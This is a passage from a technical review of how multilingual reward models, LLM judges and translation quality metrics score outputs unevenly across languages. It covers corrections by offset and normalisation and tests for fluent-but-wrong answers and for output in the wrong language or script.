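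In an apparently contrary finding, *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, gave answers scores with a similar average and spread in every language tested. But two small language models had written these answers separately in each language, so they were not translations of the same text. If the models wrote worse answers in smaller languages, an evaluator that was more lenient in those languages could produce equal averages. A developer who looks only at the scores of ordinary outputs has the same problem, because those averages combine output quality with evaluator leniency, whereas parallel content holds quality roughly constant.

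### Uncertainty as a possible cause

Language models generally do worse in languages they have seen less of, so we might expect lower scores there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator that is unsure what good text looks like in a language applies a looser standard. To test this, they measured how unexpected each answer was to the base model from which the reward model was made:

NLL = −Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

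The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. With all four reward models combined, languages with a higher average NLL had higher average scores (Spearman correlation 0.81). For individual models, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.67.

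Zhou and colleagues used the total for each answer rather than the average per token, because tokenisers cut unfamiliar languages into more pieces and averaging over them hides the difference between languages. For the base model of URM, the total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the figure per token was about 34 in both. If every token adds about the same amount, the total is little more than a count of tokens, and it can't separate uncertainty about Hebrew from the way the tokeniser splits Hebrew words. A figure of 34 is also implausibly high, since guessing at random from the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give 11.8 per token, so the calculation may be wrong.

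Zhou and colleagues' other measures of uncertainty don't depend on token probabilities, and they also tended to be higher in languages with higher scores. URM rates five attributes of an answer separately, and languages where those ratings differed more tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.73). For two of the LLM judges, the researchers sampled five written judgments per answer and measured how much they differed in meaning. This variation also correlated with the scores, at 0.65 and 0.68. These results are reasonable evidence that uncertainty and generous scores go together, but not that one causes the other.

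Uncertainty also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. On hard chat, NLL alone accounted for 1.4% of the variation in the scores of the Llama-based Skywork model, and adding the language of the answer raised this to 20.5%. For BTRM, the figures were 16.1% and 18.0%. If uncertainty were the whole cause, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. On hard chat they did for BTRM in all 23 languages, but for URM they scored lower in all 23. (This comparison is partly about length, since a longer answer has a higher total NLL.)

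The choice of answers may also be part of the explanation. Son and colleagues found with their reading-comprehension exercises that evaluators in low-resource languages tend to score bad outputs higher and good ones lower. Suppose a judge gives good answers 4.5 and bad ones 2.0 in English, but 4.0 and 2.5 in a language it reads poorly. The average is 3.25 in both. Anyone who scored only the bad answers, as Zhou and colleagues did, would conclude that the judge was half a point more generous in the second language. Their data offer some support for this explanation. The reward scores were most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as we would expect if the evaluators separated good answers from bad less sharply in those languages. A developer should therefore also test good answers, because a filter that lets bad answers through may also block good ones.

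### Translations with the same errors

Translation researchers also tend to average an evaluator's scores over many languages, which assumes that the scores share one scale. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with translations that contain the same number of serious errors in every language.

Liu and colleagues started with 102 English sentences and careful human translations of them into nine languages, including Lao and Sinhala. GPT-4o damaged each translation by adding information, leaving something out, changing the meaning or leaving a phrase in English. It made one change at a time, up to eight per sentence. Native speakers then threw out any change that wasn't a real error or that affected the rest of the sentence. Six languages had two reviewers, who agreed at least 96% of the time, while Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had one. The researchers combined the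 remaining errors to make translations with zero to five of them. A translation with three errors loses 15 MQM points in any language.

The evaluators did not treat these translations equally. The table gives average scores for translations with three major errors:

| Evaluator | German | French | Japanese | Lao | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 | 85.9 |
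| xCOMET-XL | 74.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 36.1 | 37.1 |
| COMETKiwi (2023 version, no reference) | 38.5 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 55.8 |
| MetricX-23 (lower is better) | 2.9 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 6.1 |

With a cut-off of 50 on xCOMET, the average German translation with five major errors would pass with a score of 55.0, while the average Lao translation with two major errors would fail with 48.6. Developers who set the cut-off on German and applied it to Lao would get such a filter, though few would choose it deliberately.

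Liu and colleagues measure the bias with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores divided by their mean. For xCOMET it rose from 10% with one error to 29% with five, and for the 2023 COMETKiwi it rose from 6% to 19%. The 2022 COMETKiwi stayed below 4%, so a newer evaluator isn't necessarily less biased. MetricX-23 stayed above 20% throughout, but its figures are hard to compare with the others because its scores for good translations are close to zero, and dividing by a small mean inflates the result.

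Damaged human translations may not resemble the output of real systems, so Liu and colleagues also checked three of the evaluators on existing MQM data for English to German and English to Russian. They again found different scores for translations of similar quality. The errors may also be easier to spot in some languages. For example, a leftover English phrase stands out more in a Sinhala sentence than in a French one, because Sinhala uses a different script.

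The writing system can affect a score. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, converted translations in five Indian languages to the Latin alphabet and scored them again with COMET-22. The words and the human ratings stayed the same, but the average score fell by 15 points in Gujarati and rose by 1 in Marathi. Annotators found no errors in the Malayalam and Hindi translations of one English sentence, yet in their original scripts the Malayalam scored 95.6 and the Hindi 33.0. This is an extreme case, but the averages also differed, from 85.7 in Gujarati to 71.8 in Hindi.

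Salvin and Hingmire attribute the effect to the tokeniser, which splits the rewritten text into more pieces that each carry less information. The encoder has probably also seen much less Gujarati in Latin letters than in Gujarati script, so unfamiliar spelling may explain part of the drop. In either case, a developer whose users type Hindi in Latin letters should test that form separately.

### Why the direction differs

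Lavie and colleagues warned that trained translation evaluators are likely to underrate translations in low-resource languages, and that scores in those languages are likely to vary more. An experiment in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) shows how an evaluator picks up the usual level of scores in a language. The researchers retrained COMET after removing either the best-rated or the worst-rated quarter of the training translations in one direction, English to German or English to Chinese. Removing the worst translations raised the model's scores for the same test translations, and removing the best lowered them. If most of the Gujarati translations in the training data were poor, the evaluator would therefore score a good Gujarati translation too low.

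Reward models are trained on comparisons, which don't set an absolute score level, so the level depends on how the base model happens to represent the text. This explains how scores can shift between languages, but not why the shifts favour languages with less text. Two possible reasons are that an uncertain evaluator applies looser standards and that its scores span a narrower range.

Translation evaluators do not always mark low-resource languages down, however, so a simple contrast with reward models that mark them up would be misleading. In XQ-MEval, COMET-22 and the 2023 COMETKiwi gave Sinhala higher scores than German, while xCOMET and MetricX-23 gave it worse ones. Part of the reason seems to be how much each evaluator's scores change when a translation contains errors. Between one error and five, the COMET-22 score fell by 23 points in German but only 13 in Sinhala. If COMET-22 misses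 errors in Sinhala, bad translations will keep high scores. The xCOMET score fell by 36 points in German and 49 in Sinhala, where it also started 22 points lower.

A developer therefore can't infer the direction of a shift from the type of evaluator or from how much data a language has. The developer also can't assume that a stricter score is safer. An evaluator that underrates Lao translations will discard good ones, which are already scarce.

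### Offsets and normalisation

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from every score in a language. Zhou and colleagues calculated this offset from their parallel answers:

offset = average score in the language − average score over all languages

If the overall average is 0 and the Hindi average is 1.5, we subtract 1.5 from every Hindi score. Raising the cut-off for Hindi by 1.5 has the same effect. For the four reward models, this changed the gap between the most and least accepted languages as follows, in percentage points:

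| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Hard chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The gap shrank by 60.9% on average. Zhou and colleagues also report that the correction removed all the variation between the languages' average scores, but it does this by definition, so the result isn't evidence that a single offset is enough. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, because with 100 answers per language we would expect a gap of roughly 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages even if their true acceptance rates were equal.

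An offset doesn't correct differences in spread, which matter most for strict cut-offs. After the correction, the standard deviation of the reward scores was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If the scores follow a bell curve in each language, a cut-off 12 points above the shared average would pass 2.1% of the English answers and 0.5% of the Persian ones.

Liu and colleagues correct the spread too, by converting each score to

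z = (score − mean for the language) / standard deviation for the language

They calculated the means and standard deviations from the translations with known numbers of errors. To test the method, they ranked translations in all nine languages together and compared the ranking with the known quality using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For single translations, normalisation raised tau from 0.42 to 0.48 with COMET-22 and from 0.44 to 0.49 with xCOMET, but only from 0.44 to 0.45 with the 2022 COMETKiwi. These modest gains may be smaller on new text, because the means and standard deviations came from the same 102 sentences as the test. On real English-to-German and English-to-Spanish translations, the correlation between the 2023 COMETKiwi's ranking of systems and the human ranking rose only from 0.45 to 0.47.

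Salvin and Hingmire go further and match the whole distribution, so that the median score is the same in every language, and so is every other percentile. Across their five languages, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.399. But a correction that keeps the order of the scores can't improve the ranking within a language. If COMET-22 scores a bad Marathi translation above a good one, the bad one will still score higher after the correction. Zhou and colleagues corrected reward scores for averages, but 18.8% of the variation in the corrected scores still depended on both the language and the particular answer, which no adjustment to a whole language can remove.

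All of these corrections need samples of equal quality in every language. Suppose a developer calculates the offsets from a chatbot's ordinary answers, and the chatbot writes worse in Yoruba than in English. Making the average scores equal will then hide this difference, and the filter will accept the same share of answers in both languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* avoids this problem by normalising scores and comparing systems only within each language pair.

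Comparing several evaluators can reveal some shifts without human labels. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six LLMs judge the same software outputs in eight languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's average was 36 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points below it in Spanish. Their method calculates how unusual each judge is in each language:

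shift = judge's average in the language − judge's average in all languages − all judges' average in the language + overall average

Subtracting this shift makes the judges' relative leniency the same in every language. But if all six judges score Swahili 5 points too low, the first and third terms both fall by 5, the second and fourth fall by equal amounts, and the shift stays the same. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that only an outside standard, such as human ratings, can correct an error that every judge shares. This limitation is serious because Zhou and colleagues' evaluators largely agreed on which languages deserved the highest scores. The method would also remove a real difference in skill if one judge were better at Spanish.

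Any correction by language also depends on identifying the language correctly, which is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

Measuring a shift in scores between two languages takes less data than measuring a small difference in accuracy, provided that the answers in one language are translations of those in the other. In Zhou and colleagues' corrected scores, about 81% of the variation was common to all languages, because a poor answer tends to score low in each of them. With 100 translated pairs, the margin of error for the shift is therefore about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for 100 unrelated answers in each language. Either sample would be enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. A speaker of the language should check the translated answers first, because a lower score may be correct if the translation is clumsy.

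Even a well-measured offset only makes one language's scores match another's. If the English cut-off accepts too many bad answers, the corrected Swahili cut-off will probably do the same. To find out what a cut-off means in Swahili, the developer needs Swahili speakers to judge a random sample of the answers that pass and another of those that fail. If they find 90% of 200 passing answers acceptable, the margin of error is about 4 points. The failing sample is needed because 90% of the passing answers could be acceptable even if the filter discards most of the good Swahili answers.

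## Testing for fluent answers that are wrong or off the point

A filter with a well-chosen cut-off for Swahili can still accept a well-written answer to a different question. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers accurately can make the same mistake, and its developer won't notice if the test set contains few fluent, off-topic answers. Testing for this fault requires outputs that people have written or altered to expose it.

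### Why fluency is an easy clue

In most training data, the outputs that read well are also the correct ones, because a model that writes poor Swahili usually misunderstands Swahili questions too. Suppose annotators preferred the more fluent answer in 80% of the training pairs. A reward model that detects only fluency can then give the more fluent answer an 80% chance every time, and its average loss will be

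−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

compared with 0.69 for guessing. To reduce the loss further, the model has to check the answer against the prompt, which takes a much better understanding of the language. In a language with little text, training may never get that far.

QE models can take the same shortcut, since judging whether a translation reads naturally requires only the target language. The gap between how well a model judges fluency and how well it judges meaning is greatest for translations from a low-resource language into English. For example, a model may be strong in English but weak in Sinhala, so it can judge the style of an English translation much better than whether it matches the meaning of the Sinhala sentence.

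### Scoring with part of the input missing

A simple way to look for this shortcut is to hide part of the input and see how accurate the model still is. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, examined QE datasets after pre-trained multilingual models had dominated WMT's 2019 task. They found that QE models could do well without seeing the source, or without seeing the translation. The source alone helps predict quality because complicated sentences tend to get worse translations. They also found that most translations in the datasets had good scores, and that the data contained statistical patterns that happened to match the human ratings. They concluded that the models might capture fluency and the complexity of the source, but could not effectively judge whether a translation kept the source's meaning.

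These findings concern models and data from 2020. WMT's segment-level measure now compares only translations of the same text, so the complexity of the source no longer helps an evaluator score well, but the fluency of the translation still can. To find out how much it helps, the WMT25 organisers included two controls, called sentinels, that lack essential information by design. Sentinel-src is given only the source, and sentinel-cand only the translation. If a sentinel does nearly as well as the real evaluators, the test may be rewarding the wrong skill.

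On the 14 language pairs with references, sentinel-cand came very close to some much larger models at the segment level:

| Evaluator | Input | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-No-Ref, built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model | Source and translation | 0.833 | 0.499 |

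Ties make this comparison misleading, so it does not show that GPT-4.1 ignores the source. GPT-4.1's whole-number scores are often equal, which lowers its accuracy on the segment-level measure, while sentinel-cand's scores almost never are. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) suspect a similar effect in their evaluator of the same name, an LLM trained to analyse a translation in writing before scoring it. Averaging several of its scores for each translation improved its results mainly at the segment level.

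By a rough calculation, breaking GPT-4.1's ties with a coin toss could raise its score from 0.489 to about 0.55, even though a coin toss adds no information about the translations. Suppose GPT-4.1 gave equal scores in 30% of the pairs, and people also rated 19% of those pairs as ties. Breaking all of GPT-4.1's ties at random would lose the 6 points it earned for shared ties but gain about 12 points from lucky guesses.

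At the system level, where ties matter less, GPT-4.1 was far ahead of sentinel-cand. This doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 used the source, because it may be a much better judge of fluency than sentinel-cand, a small model trained on WMT ratings up to 2022. To find out, the organisers would have had to run GPT-4.1 without the source.

The result is more worrying for COMETKiwi. Its scores are continuous, so ties can't explain its weak result. It is built in much the same way as sentinel-cand but is also given the source, yet it did slightly worse at both levels. The source therefore seems to have helped it very little on these texts. The length of the WMT25 texts may be partly responsible, since COMETKiwi has to fit the source and the translation into one input of limited size.

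When Lavie and colleagues left out the translation systems that developers had probably tuned on automatic metrics, sentinel-cand's system-level score rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest rise of any evaluator. Developers are unlikely to have tuned systems on sentinel-cand itself, but tuning on metrics such as COMET probably made translations look better on their own without raising human ratings as much.

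### Unrelated and drifting translations

Partial-input tests show what an evaluator could be relying on. A more direct test is to give it a fluent output that is clearly wrong. Tan and colleagues did this with an existing set of unusual cases, to which they added 50 random sentences in the target language as "translations" of sources they had nothing to do with. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, except for MetricX-24, whose scores run from −25 (worst) to 0:

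| Evaluator | Reference | Unrelated translation | Text with an empty source | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | No | 42.0 | 67.7 | 54.9 |
| xCOMET | Yes | 20.3 | 64.1 | 73.8 |
| MetricX-24 | No | −24.3 | −5.9 | −7.3 |
| GEMBA-ESA, built on GPT-4 | No | 1.3 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Remedy-R, 32 billion parameters | No | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

COMETKiwi gave an average of 68 to text that was supposedly a translation of nothing, so an ordinary-looking sentence earns a respectable score by itself. It did mark unrelated translations down to 42, but a developer whose cut-off was 40 would still have accepted many of them. GPT-4 recognised nearly all of them as worthless. (Remedy-R's good results are for the team's own model, on a test the team helped to build.)

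MetricX-24 gave unrelated translations almost the lowest possible score, probably because its developers had trained it on artificial examples of them. But it scored an empty translation at −7.3, far from the bottom of its scale, even though, according to Tan and colleagues, its artificial training examples also included empty translations. Training an evaluator on an obvious failure therefore doesn't guarantee that it will give that failure a low score.

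Translations that are only partly wrong are harder to detect. In 2025, Tan and three of the same colleagues submitted CoDrift, a challenge set of 3,326 items in three language pairs, to WMT. Each translation begins faithfully and then drifts into fluent text that has no basis in the source. For example, "The clinic is closed on Monday because the nurse is ill" might be translated correctly and followed by two sentences of advice on avoiding flu. An LLM wrote several continuations for each source sentence, and the team varied their length and how close they stayed to the topic. Researchers can therefore test whether an evaluator misses only short additions, or only those on a related subject.

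Lavie and colleagues report that COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy (the translation evaluator that Tan and Monz trained as a reward model) often gave such translations high scores. They give no figures for the individual evaluators, so we can't tell from their report which one has this fault worst. Their finding suggests that rejecting completely unrelated text, as MetricX-24 does, is not enough. A drifting translation matches its source for a sentence or two, which may earn it a good score.

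*M^2PO* (2025) found a similar weakness for missing content. It tested evaluators on HalOmi, a set of translations that people had labelled for invented and omitted content. When the test included partial omissions, a large COMETKiwi model's performance fell by 11.6 points and xCOMET's by 10.8. *M^2PO* calls this a blind spot for translations that read well but are incomplete.

### Evidence against a general blind spot

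In other tests, COMETKiwi noticed small errors very well. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) gave it 1,850 pairs of translations between English and Greek, each with a correct version and one containing an error. It scored the correct version higher in 94.5% of them. Accuracy depended on the type of error:

| Error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 100.0 |
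| Negation | 99.3 |
| Omission | 99.3 |
| Name | 98.7 |
| Pronoun or reference | 89.3 |
| Tense or aspect | 82.7 |
| Date or time | 72.0 |

COMETKiwi was right on 99% of negation errors, which an evaluator that considered only fluency could hardly manage unless the altered sentences were also clumsy. So it can compare meanings, at least in Greek, which has far more digital text than most of the languages discussed here. It did worse on dates and times, but five general models that only measure how similar two sentences are in meaning were right on 93–100% of those errors, so a weakness in one evaluator may not exist in another.

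The omission results can be reconciled with *M^2PO* because the two tests measure different things. The two translations in each Greek pair differed only in the error, so nothing else affected the gap between their scores. Without a correct version for comparison, an evaluator can reliably detect an omission only if it lowers the score by more than scores normally vary between sentences. The median gap in the Greek pairs was only 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores of correct translations have a standard deviation of 0.10, and an error lowers the score by 0.044, a faulty translation of one sentence will score below a correct translation of another only 62% of the time. An evaluator with excellent results on minimal pairs may therefore still be a poor filter for single translations.

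Shayegh, Peter and colleagues found in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) that the scores of current translation metrics generally correlate more strongly with how well a translation keeps the meaning than with its fluency. WMT's standard method for comparing metrics also favours those that concentrate on meaning. But a correlation over ordinary translations is weak evidence of how metrics score rare failures such as drift. An evaluator also needs to understand both languages to compare meanings, so it may well judge meaning less reliably in a language that barely appears in its training data.

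### What has been tried with AI answers

Two of the multilingual benchmarks for reward models and LLM judges contain something close to these tests. Son and colleagues' scrambled reading-comprehension exercises are fluent texts whose parts don't belong together. The judge that gave one of them full marks in Amharic was therefore rewarding fluent text that is off the point.

The hard chat category of M-RewardBench includes pairs in which the rejected answer is a polished reply to a similar but different instruction. But the category mixes several kinds of difficulty, so a developer can't use accuracy on it to work out how often an evaluator wrongly prefers an off-topic answer in Hindi.

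Translation researchers have done more to test for specific errors. *ACES* (2022) collected challenge sets for accuracy errors in 146 language pairs, because earlier sets for testing metrics had covered only high-resource pairs such as English and German. A developer testing AI answers in a small language will usually have to make their own set.

### Testing with the prompt removed or mismatched

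A developer who already has a few hundred human-judged pairs can start by scoring them again without the prompts. If a reward model is right on 74% of 300 pairs with the prompts and 71% without them, nearly all of its accuracy comes from the answers alone. This may not be a fault, because people may have preferred the better-written answer in most pairs, and an answer such as "The capital of Kenya is Mombasa" is wrong whatever the question was. An empty prompt may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a neutral one such as "Answer in Swahili" is worth trying too.

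To separate fluency from correctness, the annotators can also mark which answer in each pair reads better. The informative pairs are those in which the answer that reads better is the worse one. If the answer that reads better is also the better answer in 80% of the 300 pairs, the other 60 are enough to reveal a large problem. An evaluator that is right on only 30% of those 60 pairs but 85% of the rest depends heavily on fluency, even though its overall accuracy is 74%.

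The next test pairs each good answer with a good answer to another question and scores both under the first answer's prompt. A reward model's scores are not necessarily comparable between prompts, so if one answer were scored under its own prompt and then under a wrong one, a fall in the score could be meaningless. The evaluator should pick the right answer almost every time when the questions are unrelated. The test is harder when both questions are about the same topic, such as malaria. To make a version of CoDrift, native speakers can join the first half of one good answer to the end of another and smooth the transition.

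### Building minimal pairs with native speakers

Minimal pairs test whether an evaluator notices one wrong detail. Each pair has two answers that are equally natural and differ only in a fact, a negation, a number or a name. The prompt should include a short notice, passage or other text that shows which answer is right. Otherwise the test depends on whether the evaluator already knows the fact.

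Even careful editing can leave a clue in the altered answer, such as a slightly unusual word. We can remove the advantage this gives by writing two prompts for each pair, so that each answer is right once. Here is a Swahili example about a medicine:

| | Answer A: "Unaweza kunywa dawa hii ukiwa mjamzito" (You can take this medicine when pregnant) | Answer B: "Huwezi kunywa dawa hii ukiwa mjamzito" (You can't take this medicine when pregnant) |
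|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: the leaflet says it is safe in pregnancy | 2.1 (right) | 1.4 (wrong) |
| Prompt 2: the leaflet says it is unsafe in pregnancy | 1.9 (wrong) | 1.5 (right) |

The invented reward scores favour answer A by 0.7 under prompt 1 and by 0.4 under prompt 2. We can split these gaps into two parts:

preference for A whatever the prompt = (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55

effect of the prompt = (0.7 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.15

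So the leaflet changes the reward model's scores, but not nearly enough to overcome its preference for "can". The model gets both prompts right only if the effect of the prompt is larger than its preference for one answer over the other. A test with prompt 1 alone would have marked this model correct.

Native speakers need to make the changes because a small change often affects the rest of the sentence. Swahili expresses this negation inside the verb, by changing "unaweza" to "huwezi". Changing one tablet to two turns "kidonge kimoja" into "vidonge viwili", and replacing only the number would create a grammatical error that reveals the wrong answer. Times need particular care because Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise. They call 8 a.m. "saa mbili asubuhi", literally "hour two in the morning", which an evaluator that has seen little Swahili may take for two o'clock.

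An LLM can draft the changes if speakers check them. *XQ-MEval*'s instructions are a useful model because they require one small change at a time. To create an omission, the LLM selects part of the sentence, picks a word or phrase in it that carries important information, deletes only that, and puts the sentence back together. It also has to output what it selected at each step, so a reviewer can easily see what it changed. In a language the LLM writes badly, it may be quicker for the speakers to make the changes themselves.

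The two answers should also be about equally long. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that QE metrics systematically give longer translations lower scores than shorter ones of the same quality. Such a metric could reject an answer with an invented detail just because the detail makes it longer. Many reward models instead favour long answers, which would make the same error look harder to detect than it is.

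Some pairs should contain a harmless change, such as a synonym, to show how much the scores move when nothing important has changed. If a synonym moves a score as much as a wrong dosage does, the evaluator isn't reliably detecting wrong dosages. The GAMBIT+ challenge set uses the same idea to test for gender bias. It gives QE models masculine and feminine translations of sentences that don't specify a person's gender, in 33 language pairs, so the two versions should get nearly the same score. According to Lavie and colleagues, every evaluator tested scored them differently, with average gaps ranging from under 4% to over 100% after normalisation.

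### Reading the results

Suppose speakers write 200 sets like the one about the medicine, each with two prompts and two answers, and the reward model gives these results:

| What differs | Sets | Both prompts right | One right | Neither right | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 50 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 93% |
| Other fact | 50 | 36 | 12 | 2 | 84% |
| Number or time | 50 | 21 | 27 | 2 | 69% |
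| Negation | 50 | 17 | 31 | 2 | 65% |

The evaluator's overall pairwise accuracy is 78%, which would look acceptable on a leaderboard. But it picked the right answer under both prompts in only 34% of the negation sets, with a margin of error of about 13 points. An evaluator that ignored the prompt would favour the same answer both times, so it would get exactly one prompt right in every set, for a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Random guessing would also give 50%, but it would get both prompts right in about a quarter of the sets and neither right in another quarter.

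This difference helps to explain the errors. The reward model in the table got neither prompt right in only 2 of the 50 negation sets, far fewer than the 12 or 13 we would expect from guessing. It usually favours one of the answers whatever the leaflet says. The developer can check whether this is nearly always the affirmative answer, which would show a consistent bias towards "yes". With an LLM judge, equal scores should go in a separate column, because failing to tell the answers apart is different from confidently picking the wrong one.

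Running the same sets in English shows whether the evaluator's errors are specific to Swahili. If it gets both prompts right in 90% of the English negation sets but only 34% of the Swahili ones, it probably doesn't understand Swahili negation well enough. If it does badly in both languages, a better Swahili model may not help. The English versions should have the same facts and roughly the same length, and someone who reads both languages should confirm that the Swahili sets are no more ambiguous than the English ones.

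Minimal pairs can't show how often real answers contain these errors. A reward model that misses a third of wrong times may do little harm in a chatbot that rarely mentions times, but a lot in one that books clinic appointments. To estimate the risk, native speakers should also check a sample of the real answers that the evaluator scored highest, along with the prompts, and count the fluent ones that are wrong.

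## Testing for the wrong language, dialect or script

An answer can be fluent, correct and relevant but useless because it is in the wrong language. Someone who asks for advice in Bhojpuri may get good advice in Hindi. Lavie and colleagues report that several translation systems at WMT25 made this kind of mistake. The systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when asked for Egyptian Arabic. Some produced a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri, and some wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The automatic scores used to pick systems for human assessment hadn't revealed any major problem with these systems.

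### Why models switch language and evaluators miss it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on what usually comes next in its training text. Hindi and Bhojpuri share a script and many words, but there is far more Hindi text. After a word that belongs to both languages, a Hindi continuation will often be more probable, and each Hindi word makes another more likely. The instruction to write in Bhojpuri has to outweigh this tendency throughout the answer.

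Mislabelled training text adds to the problem. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in HPLT 3.0, a large collection of web text sorted by language. Half of its "Bosnian" was Serbian in Latin script, and its Ligurian section had become a "trash bin" for text that the sorting tool couldn't place. A developer who trusts such labels has less Ligurian text than they think, and may train a model to write something else when asked for Ligurian.

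Evaluators miss when a translation is in the wrong language because cross-lingual transfer works by treating related languages alike, so a Hindi translation can score as well as a Bhojpuri one. COMETKiwi also receives only the source and the translation, not the language the user wanted.

Tan and Monz found that all the neural metrics they compared did poorly on the wrong-language part of the *ACES* challenge set. They attribute this to the translations having the right meaning but being in the wrong language. An untranslated copy of the source is an extreme case. Tan and colleagues found that xCOMET gave such copies an average score of 82 out of 100, while their own metric, Remedy-R, scored them very low.

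A reward model or LLM judge has more to go on, because the prompt usually names the language or is written in it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* calls fluent output in the wrong language a common pitfall of QE, and the organisers therefore named the target language in their judges' instructions. In Egyptian Arabic, those judges disagreed sharply with a large version of COMETKiwi about two systems:

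| Evaluator | Translations by AyaExpanse-8B, a small open model | Translations by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi-XL | 0.596 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 61.6 | 84.1 |
| Command A (Cohere) as judge | 66.1 | 78.4 |

COMETKiwi would produce this pattern if it favoured Modern Standard Arabic and the small model wrote more of it. That explanation is only plausible, because the scores alone don't show which dialect each system used. GPT-4.1 may also have favoured its own translations, but that wouldn't explain Command A's scores.

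LLM judges can still miss foreign words, as GPT-4o often did in the reward benchmark by Son and colleagues.

### Catastrophic translations at WMT25

Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if its human score was below 10 out of 100, and tested whether evaluators could find such translations. An evaluator flags every translation that scores below some cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged translations that really are catastrophic, and recall is the share of catastrophic translations that it flags. F1 combines the two:

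F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are some of the results, in percent. The first three languages are the ones in which systems often used the wrong language, dialect or script:

| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 |
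| Polyic-3, a fine-tuned encoder | 81 | 67 | 33 | 48 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 |
| COMET-22 (uses a reference) | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| chrF (uses a reference) | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| sentinel-cand (sees only the translation) | 80 | 54 | 32 | 41 |
| sentinel-src (sees only the source) | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The second annotator beat every evaluator in the first three languages, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 beat the second annotator in Icelandic. This suggests that evaluators are particularly weak at judging output in the wrong language or script. But part of the difference may come from the annotators, who can agree more easily on an output that is plainly in the wrong language than on whether a very bad Icelandic translation deserves an 8 or a 12.

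Polyic-3 had the best result of any evaluator in Bhojpuri and GPT-4.1 the best in Serbian, but each did badly in the other language. Claude 4 came closest to doing well in both. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the LLMs that lead the WMT26 results may well do better.

Even these figures overstate how well the evaluators would perform in use. Lavie and colleagues set each evaluator's cut-off to maximise its F1 against human ratings of the same translations. A developer has no human ratings for new outputs and must set the cut-off in advance, so the real F1 will usually be lower. Picking the best of 45 evaluators after seeing the results inflates the reported F1 further. To avoid both problems, a developer can choose the evaluator and the cut-off using one half of the rated outputs and calculate F1 on the other half.

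F1 also doesn't measure language detection alone, because annotators can score a translation below 10 for other reasons. In Serbian, translations in Latin script share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should give them all very low scores, which would make them easy to detect. Its F1 of 17% suggests that annotators didn't score every Latin-script translation below 10, or that many of the translations they scored below 10 had a different fault.

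### Why 84% means little in Arabic

The Arabic results look much better than the others, but an evaluator could get most of the way there by flagging every translation. Its recall would then be 1, and its precision would equal p, the share of translations that are catastrophic. This gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Since the cut-offs were chosen to maximise F1, flagging everything was always an option, and no evaluator should score lower than this. Nineteen of the 45 evaluators scored exactly 76% in Arabic, including sentinel-src, which never sees the translation. That is almost certainly the floor. Solving for p gives

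p = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.76 / 1.24 = 0.61

So about 61% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. At that rate, an F1 between 76% and 84% is little better than having no evaluator. Out of 1,000 translations, about 610 would be catastrophic. If GPT-4.1 flagged all 610, its F1 of 84% would mean it also flagged about 230 of the other 390. If Claude 4 also flagged all 610, it would have flagged more than 90% of the acceptable translations. The human annotators, with an F1 of 98%, disagreed on only about 25 of the 1,000.

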